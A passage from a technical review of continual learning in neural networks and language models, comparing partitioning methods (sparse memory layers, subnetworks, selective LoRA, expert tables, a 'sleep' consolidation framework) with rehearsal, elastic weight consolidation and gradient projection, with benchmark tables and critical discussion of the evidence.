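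Sparse reading did not protect the old knowledge, even though the memory layer read only 32 slots in a million. The damage came from writing to the few slots that almost all inputs read. When the method stopped writing to those slots, inputs could still read them safely. The protection therefore comes mainly from separate writing, as in PackNet. Unlike PackNet, the memory does not freeze slots permanently, so a later fact can overwrite them.

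How well the comparison with ordinary text works depends on which text is sampled. When Lin and colleagues took the background batches from the trivia questions, the model forgot significantly more, because the score no longer identified the slots that matter for other subjects.

A fact seems to need few slots. The paraphrases and the question about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* shared 169 slots, but updating 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts require 500,000 updates to a pool of a million slots, so the memory was far from crowded. A stream of 100,000 facts would rewrite the average slot 50 times, and the experiment does not show how much would survive. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in stored documents is the natural solution today. They hope the method will extend to skills such as coding,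 where looking things up is less useful, but they tested only facts.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues built the memory layer in before pretraining, but most models have no such layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feedforward networks in the small Qwen 2.5 model with memory layers, then trained these layers on general instructions until the model recovered. The model then learned to answer new questions quickly, while a fully fine-tuned model learned less and got worse at school mathematics.

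Another score, $p\log(p/q)$, did better than TF-IDF on one set of questions and worse on another. Here $p$ is a slot's share of the reads in the current batch, and $q$ is its share of the reads on ordinary text.

In a later study from the same group, Gupta and colleagues trained the model three times through a set of 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They put a memory of 16,384 slots in each of three layers and updated 512 slots per memory at each step. The table gives averages over several runs. The sparse versions use the $p\log(p/q)$ score. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

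| | Medical questions (new task) | Trivia questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory in place of the feedforward networks | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory added beside them | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory kept almost all of the old performance but improved on the medical questions by only 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With Lin and colleagues' scoring formula, its gain was just 0.2 points. The test had 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two are uncertain, but the ranking matches the usual trade-off between learning and forgetting.

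This is weak evidence that sparse updates caused the low forgetting. Three passes through 60,000 questions in batches of 16 take 11,250 steps. With 512 slots updated per step, the average slot received about 350 updates, compared with half an update in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The updates were sparse at each step but not over the whole run. The model may have kept its old abilities mainly because all its original weights stayed frozen and the new memory contributed little, since it started at a hundredth of full strength. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of local updates from that of the preparatory training.

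### Confining updates to part of an ordinary model

A trainer can also look for partitions that a pretrained model already has. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, sorted instructions into six categories from a classification used in education: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They measured the importance of each weight $\theta_k$ for a category by the average size of its gradient over $M$ examples:

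$$A_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial L(x_m, y_m)}{\partial \theta_k}\right|$$

Each category's sub-network consisted of the highest-scoring weights in each matrix. Any two of the six sub-networks overlapped by less than 0.002%. Whether that is less than chance would produce depends on their size, since two random sets that each contained 0.45% of the weights would also share about 0.002% of all weights. The loss $L$ also measured how well the model named an instruction's category, but the weights that matter for recognising an analysis question may not be the ones that do the analysis.

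Jiang and colleagues' method, CiMEO, uses a frozen classifier to assign each new instruction to a category, and training changes only that category's sub-network. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.5 billion weights on 1.4 million instructions and averaged its accuracy over five tests of programming, exam questions and mathematics. CiMEO scored 38.9%, the highest of the roughly 15 methods they compared, although it was not the best on any single test. A variant of LoRA came second with 38.2%. Full fine-tuning scored 24.2%, below the model's 26.9% before this training. On school mathematics, full fine-tuning cut accuracy from 66.9% to 39.3%, while the model trained with CiMEO scored 67.6%.

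The averages are hard to interpret because the starting model and several of the trained ones scored about 0% on one four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. This suggests that they failed to answer in the expected format, so part of any improvement may come from learning that format. Without that test, CiMEO still leads, with 41.4% against 38.6% for the next best method.

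The experiment is better evidence for choosing the weights carefully than for isolation. When Jiang and colleagues updated random weights or those with the smallest gradients instead of the high-gradient weights, the model forgot little on some tests but also learned little. Confining updates to any small set of weights limits forgetting, but the model needs the right set to learn.

The isolation is also only partial. CiMEO uses the whole network for every input, so changing weights reserved for training on analysis questions can still worsen its answers to memory questions. PackNet's masks prevent this.

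### Choosing layers for a new language

Owodunni and Kumar added languages to a model by training only some of its layers. They relied on earlier evidence that a multilingual model's first layers process text in its original language, the middle layers work largely in English, and the last layers translate back. Their method, LayRA, applies LoRA to the first ten and last two layers of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights. It also trains the layers that convert words to numbers and back, and freezes everything else.

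The next table shows results after training on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili. The test is to identify which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, so guessing scores 50%.

| | English | Spanish | Thai | Swahili (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 81.4% | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 72.0% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| LoRA in all layers | 88.0% | 70.6% | 56.6% | 66.2% |
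| LayRA | 87.0% | 69.6% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

Most of the protection in this test came from LoRA, and applying it to only some layers made little further difference. Across all their tests and languages, Owodunni and Kumar found that LayRA preserved the old languages best but learned the new ones least. Image networks could share their early layers between tasks. LayRA instead retrains the early layers and freezes the middle ones, presumably because a new language changes the form of the input more than the reasoning about it.

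When the model learned two languages in sequence, it partly forgot the first. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 52.0% in Galician if it learned Swahili afterwards and 54.8% if it learned Galician last. Training on both together gave 56.1%. Training two separate copies of the model and averaging their weights gave 54.0%. On a second test, the paper reports the same scores for the averaged model and the starting model in five of six languages, which looks more like a copying error than perfect retention.

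Results for training only selected layers are more favourable in translation, tested on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. According to *LLaMAX2* (2025), full fine-tuning made the smaller model translate worse in most languages, and LoRA training also left both models worse than the originals in most languages. Training only selected layers improved on the original model in 27 of 28 settings.

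### Separation built in during pretraining

Many large models are mixtures of experts, so they already contain a form of partition. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) compared a mixture of experts with a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. The two had similar losses after pretraining, although the dense model used about a billion weights per token and the mixture half as many. They then trained each model on books, mathematics, code or German, with the mixture's router frozen.

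The dense model and the ordinary mixture learned the new material about equally well, but the dense model forgot 21% more. A third design, which also routed tokens to separate attention operators (the parts that combine information across tokens), forgot only 3% less than the ordinary mixture. Its last block uses all the attention operators, so different subjects still overlap there. Replacing a quarter of the new text with old text reduced forgetting by about 70% in all three models, far more than any difference between designs.

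Wu tested separation on a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion ordinary weights and a memory table of 320 million rows. A hash of the last two or three tokens determines which 16 rows the model reads for each token, much as hashing chose the memory locations in Albus's robot-arm controller. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, including Navajo and Amharic, one language after another. He compared changing only the table rows that the model read for the training examples, training one LoRA adapter throughout, and training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the model.

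| | Table only | One LoRA adapter | New adapter per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Programming problems solved, of 64 (51 before) | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Final accuracy on the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Average change on the first six languages after learning them | −7.3 points | −11.7 points | −7.0 points |

Changing the table left general ability nearly intact. The large swings in the LoRA versions' mathematics scores mostly reflect how often the grading program could read the model's final answer. But the table-only version learned the hard languages poorly. Just after learning Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, while the LoRA versions got 31 or 32. The new languages also overwrote one another. Measured by prediction error on the correct answers, the table-only version forgot earlier languages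 as much as the single-adapter version did, and about twice as much as the version with separate adapters.

Wu traces this to table rows that several languages share. Each language used at least 51,000 rows and shared only 1,277 to 4,911 of them with earlier languages, but the shared rows included those for the fixed wording around every question. Every training example used these rows, so training on each language changed them. The table therefore separated the new tasks from the old knowledge but not from one another. The results come from a single run with one order of languages, though Wu found a similar pattern when adding an empty table to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights.

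The follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), stored new material in a removable patch on the same table. A small trained network writes the patch without backpropagation. Training on later languages lowered accuracy on earlier ones by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. However, the model had learned almost nothing that it could forget, and it ended with 12 fewer correct answers out of 448 than before training. Every example wrote to the same eight rows, which grew to between 4 and 12 times their original size. Setting the patch to zero on those rows removed more than 98% of the change it caused near the table on mathematics questions.

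This approach also works only if the model uses its memory. *Think Twice* (2026), the developer's technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with similar tables, one of which held almost 1.8 billion weights. During training, the gates that control how much the table contributes closed almost completely. The larger model worked very slightly better without its table, so the developers removed the tables from both models before release. For the next version, they plan a table of 50 billion weights to hold rare facts, stored outside the main processors' memory.

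## What does partitioning cost, compared with rehearsal and with protecting important weights?

Partitioning protects old learning by reserving weights, which later tasks can then no longer train. The main alternatives keep every weight trainable. Rehearsal continues training on old examples or imitations of them. Elastic weight consolidation makes the weights that matter to old tasks harder to change, and gradient projection blocks only the changes that would alter outputs on old tasks.

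### Rehearsal

Rehearsal makes sequential training resemble interleaved training. The system keeps a sample of old examples in a buffer and adds some of them to every batch of new ones. When training on a new task moves the output for an old example away from its target, the next training step that includes that example moves it back toward the target.

Rehearsal can work with a small buffer. In the radar benchmark, Rabie and colleagues stored 5,120 signals, little more than 1% of the training data, and mixed 128 of them with every 256 new ones. But a fixed buffer holds fewer examples of each task as tasks accumulate. This one would hold 512 signals per task after ten tasks and about 51 after a hundred. To make better use of a small buffer, *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) describes estimating the next update and rehearsing the stored examples whose error it would raise most.

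When privacy or storage limits rule out keeping old examples, the system has to imitate them. Van Deventer and colleagues' pseudo-rehearsal did this with random inputs on a unit square. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues point out in *A continual learning survey* (2019) that random inputs cannot cover the space of full-size images. Generative rehearsal instead trains a second network to produce imitations of old inputs. That network also learns its tasks in sequence, so it needs protection from forgetting.

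Learning without Forgetting needs no stored examples or generator because it preserves the network's earlier outputs on the new task's inputs. This technique, called distillation, works best when the new inputs resemble the old ones. In De Lange and colleagues' tests, average forgetting was 3.1 points when the tasks were random groups of object classes, and 13.8 points when each task covered a different branch of life, such as birds, fungi or insects.

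### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. Suppose weight $i$ has the value $v_i$ after task A. During task B, the network minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - v_i)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on task B, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring with stiffness $F_i$.

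The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix. It is the average, over task A's data, of the squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to an answer. Near a minimum of the loss it equals the second derivative, so it measures how sharply the loss on task A rises as weight $i$ moves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule, using the probability distribution over the weights given task A's data as the prior for task B. That distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it by a bell curve with its own width for each weight.

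In the three-feature example, the weights after learning $a$ are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Their importances are 1, 1 and 0, because $a$ does not use the third feature. Training on $b$ with the penalty leaves the first two weights in place and moves the third to −1.5. The output is then −1 for $b$ and still 1 for $a$, so both are correct. If all three weights had an importance of 1 (with $\lambda = 1$), the outputs would settle at 0.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$, and both would be wrong.

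Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same difference on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. An equal penalty on every weight slowed the forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC slowed the forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. They also compared which weights were important to each task. When two tasks differed only in a small central square of pixels, they relied on similar weights in every layer. When the scrambling covered nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared the later ones. EWC therefore produced a rough partition in the early layers when the tasks were different enough.

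They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, which came up in random order and could return. The maximum total score was 10, which meant at least human level on every game. Plain training never scored above 1, while the agent with EWC learned several games. But that agent also used some rehearsal and some partitioning, since it kept a separate buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised and reserved a few weights in each layer for each game.

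How well EWC protects a learned task depends on how well it estimates each weight's importance. De Lange and colleagues note that a common shortcut computes $F_i$ from the gradients of the training loss. Those gradients are close to zero once the network has learned the task, so the penalty ends up too weak. EWC also penalizes changes to each weight separately. In the three-feature example, raising the first weight and lowering the second by the same amount does not affect the output for $a$, but the penalty still resists it.

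### Gradient projection

Gradient projection allows that kind of change. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that every update to a layer's weights is a combination of the inputs that reached the layer. After each task, they pass a sample of its examples through the network and collect the activations that enter each layer. They then find the few directions that account for most of these activations and store them as the columns of a matrix $M$. On later tasks, they subtract from each gradient $G$ its part along the stored directions:

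$$G' = G - G\,M M^\top$$

If an old input $x$ lies within the stored directions, then $MM^\top x = x$, so $G'x = Gx - Gx = 0$. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) uses this to prove that projected updates don't change a layer's output for old inputs. That output is the next layer's input, so the same argument applies to each layer up to the network's final output.

This method partitions directions in weight space instead of units. Rotating the coordinates so that the stored directions become the first $k$ axes makes old inputs zero in every later position and new updates zero in the first $k$ positions. This layout matches Loxley's blocks of features, except that new inputs can be nonzero everywhere. New tasks therefore use the old part of the weights without changing it, as in PackNet.

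Protecting directions often leaves more room for new learning than protecting individual weights. In the three-feature example, freezing the weights that $a$ uses leaves one weight free, while projection blocks one direction and leaves two free. The difference is much larger for raw pixels. One frame of Loxley's tracking task uses all 12,100 pixel weights, but 30 window locations span at most 30 directions.

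The protection is exact only for the stored directions. If they account for 95% of the squared size of the old activations, the remaining 5% is unprotected, and storing more directions leaves less room for new tasks. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) instead assigns each task a random subspace of the second-to-last layer in advance. These subspaces are perpendicular to each other, so the gradients of different tasks in that layer are too.

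According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. In the extreme case, where $b$ has the same representation as $a$ but a target of −1, projection removes the entire gradient and the network cannot learn $b$. Keeping a separate copy of the features for each task can resolve this conflict, because the task identity selects the copy. Newer versions of projection relax the constraint so that tasks can help one another, but this weakens the guarantee for old tasks.

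### Five points of comparison

| | Partitioning (PackNet, HAT) | Rehearsal | EWC | Gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | None | A stored sample, or a generator that imitates it | None | None, only the directions that old activations used |
| Task identity at test time | Needed, unless a router infers it | Not needed | Not part of the method, but it fails without it when all classes share one output layer | Not part of the method, but contradictory tasks need separate outputs |
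| Memory as tasks accumulate | One mask per task, or a whole new column in progressive networks | A fixed buffer with fewer examples per task, or a growing one | Fixed, at two or three extra copies of the weights | Grows to at most one square matrix per layer |
| Transfer between tasks | From old tasks to new ones only | In both directions | Mostly from old tasks to new ones | From old tasks to new ones only, if strict |
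| Guarantee against forgetting | Exact, if the system uses the right partition | None | None | Exact for the stored directions, approximate otherwise |

According to *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, the two obstacles to using isolation on a large scale are routing failures and eventually running out of free weights.

### Direct tests

De Lange and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of 20 classes and told every method which task each test image came from. The rehearsal buffer held 4,500 images, which took about as much memory as one copy of the network. They tuned each method's settings using only the current task's data, because a real continual learner has no access to the other tasks' data.

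| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 26.9 |
| Plain rehearsal | 37.3% | 9.2 |
| EWC | 42.4% | 7.5 |
| MAS, which measures importance by how much a weight affects the network's output | 46.9% | 1.6 |
| iCaRL, which combines rehearsal and distillation | 47.3% | −1.1 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0 |
| Training on all tasks together | 55.7% | – |

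PackNet did best although its masks took less than a third of the memory of the rehearsal buffer. With twice the buffer, iCaRL reached 48.8%, still slightly behind PackNet. PackNet also led on two harder sequences, with 60.6% on ten groups of species and 64.9% on eight very different tasks that ranged from flowers to house numbers. The next best methods reached 55.6% and 45.7%. De Lange and colleagues left rehearsal out of both sequences because the methods had no rule for dividing a buffer among tasks of very unequal size, so these two results show only that isolation beat the other methods that store no old examples.

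Rehearsal did best in the October 2026 radar benchmark. The next table gives each method's scores after five passes over each of the ten tasks, with and without task identity at test time, and the memory it needed. The network alone takes 14.8 MB.

| Method | Told the task | Not told | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.3 | 0.9 | 14.8 MB |
| PackNet | 58.9 | not tested | 33.3 MB |
| EWC | 59.3 | 0.9 | 59.2 MB |
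| HAT | 60.6 | not tested | 29.8 MB |
| Learning without Forgetting | 67.0 | 8.3 | 29.6 MB |
| Rehearsal | 67.3 | 40.5 | 34.9 MB |
| Gradient episodic memory | 68.7 | 4.2 | 182.8 MB |
| Training on all tasks so far | 73.0 | 72.5 | – |

Rehearsal and PackNet needed almost the same memory, so the comparison is close to fair. Rehearsal also did better with less memory. In a single pass, it scored 54.6 with only 1,024 stored signals (about 4 MB), while PackNet scored 51.4.

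The two benchmarks probably gave different results because their buffer sizes and training lengths differed. By the end of the sequence, De Lange and colleagues' buffer held about 22 images per class, and the network could train on each task for up to 70 epochs. The radar buffer held about 95 signals per class, and the network trained for at most five epochs. Long training on a new task gives the network more time to forget what a small buffer doesn't cover. On the radar signals, too, the network trained with rehearsal forgot more after five epochs than after one.

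When the network did not know the task, EWC did no better than no protection. Its penalty can protect an output layer that belongs to one task, but it can't stop new classes from displacing old ones in a shared output layer. Gradient episodic memory also collapsed, because it uses its stored examples only to check updates, whereas rehearsal trains on old and new classes together. The benchmark did not include a partitioned system with a router, so it doesn't show how much of this gap routing could close.

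The best results came from combining methods. Distillation on the stored examples raised rehearsal's score to 71.9 when the task was known. Gradient episodic memory with distillation and better use of its buffer reached 74.2, slightly above the score of the network trained on all the data. This system reserves no weights for particular tasks, apart from a separate output layer for each.

Isolation does better in a test on language models. *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports the highest overall score, 0.627, for O-LoRA, which restricts each task's adapter to a subspace with little interference. But O-LoRA's adapters grow with every task. EWC and a similar penalty cut forgetting by about two-thirds without this growth.

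Such rankings depend on how the methods are tested. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that reported gains depend strongly on the order of tasks, the size of the buffer and the treatment of the optimiser's state between tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, built one test framework for continual-learning methods and found that many performed much worse under more realistic constraints, such as a single pass over the data or a shared memory budget. Another of their constraints, mixing unrelated classes within each task, is especially relevant to partitioning because it removes clues that a router uses to identify the task. Benchmarks usually provide these clues by grouping related classes together.

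### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an announcement from 27 October 2026, presents a way for language models to keep taking in new facts after release. The method combines a form of partitioning with rehearsal on text that the model writes itself. *Language Models Need Sleep*, the paper behind it, describes a model whose memory is a chain of blocks. The first blocks update often and hold recent material, and the later ones update rarely and hold older material. Before an update overwrites a fast block, the model stops taking input and "sleeps":

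1. It computes the fast block's update without applying it.
2. It sets up two versions of itself. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the updated fast block, without the small experts added in earlier sleeps, and one new small expert in the next, slower block.
3. It trains only the new expert, so that the student learns to imitate the teacher on generated text.
4. It applies the update and clears the fast block's old experts, which makes room for later material.

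In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates training text about what it has recently learned. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on each candidate text and rewards the model for texts that improve the copy.

Freezing everything except a new expert protects old weights just as adding a column does in a progressive network. Unlike a partition, which belongs to one task, a sleep expert belongs to a period of time and receives whatever the faster block held at that point. A router chooses among the experts, so nobody has to supply a task identity. The new expert only learns to imitate the faster block, so old knowledge can fade a little with each transfer. Dreaming is designed to weaken the separation between experts, with the router adding randomly chosen ones to combine unrelated knowledge.

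The results are stronger evidence for the full method than for partitioning itself. In one test, the model studied 200 passages and then answered questions about them without seeing them again. Accuracy was 31.9% before study, 46.2% with the full method and 36.2% without dreaming, so the text generated by dreaming accounted for most of the gain. Removing the new experts lowered scores by only 1.0 to 1.2 points on three sets of competition mathematics problems, which measure reasoning ability, not forgetting.

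A more direct test of forgetting had models learn to translate two languages they had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context window lost most of what it had gained. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone, though two languages is a very short sequence.

### Lost transfer and the grouping of tasks

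The main objection to partitioning is that it can stop tasks from helping each other. Methods that let new tasks read old weights, such as progressive networks and PackNet, still use earlier learning to help new tasks, but they lose the improvement that later training could bring to old ones. In the radar benchmark, training on all the data improved earlier tasks by 9.2 points with one pass per task, but by only 1.8 with five. The loss therefore matters most when the system has learned each old task only partially.

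Designers can answer the objection by letting similar tasks share a partition, as Loxley proposed. They then need a way to decide which tasks are similar enough, and researchers have tried several methods.

*Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks* (2021) trains extra models to decide whether a new task is similar to an old one. For each old task, it freezes the network's features and trains a small output layer on them for the new task. It also trains a reference model without the old knowledge. If the old features give better accuracy on held-out data than the reference model, the method counts the two tasks as similar. Each new task therefore requires a new reference model and a comparison with every old task. *Toward Sustainable Continual Learning* (2022) proposes a detector that decides, without extra training, whether a new task can reuse an earlier task's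 weights or needs its own.

Sharing is harder to organise when tasks build on one another. In *Investigating the Impact of Weight Sharing Decisions on Knowledge Transfer* (2023), each task has its own sub-network and can also read those of earlier tasks. Transfer depended on how similar the tasks were and how complex the earlier task was, with complex tasks helping more. But if task B reads task A's sub-network, that sub-network becomes part of B's, so any later task that shares B's must also take A's. Partly for this reason, automatic rules for choosing what to share had difficulties, although choices made by hand showed that good sharing was possible.

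A test of whether old features help a new task shows whether the new task should read the old partition, but not whether it can safely write to it. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, gradient descent ruined the first task's unit because that unit was useful for a somewhat similar second task. A test based on old features could classify these tasks as suitable for sharing a partition.

Comparing gradients is a more direct way to test whether two tasks should update the same weights, because by the interference formula tasks help each other when their gradients point the same way. TreeLoRA, as described in *CRAFT* (2026), groups a language model's adapters by the similarity of their gradients. But gradients change during training, so two tasks that agree at the start can conflict later. The system also needs a record of the old task's gradients or some of its examples. Grouping the wrong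 tasks can do harm, as it did in the CaLLM experiments when unrelated tasks had to share an adapter.
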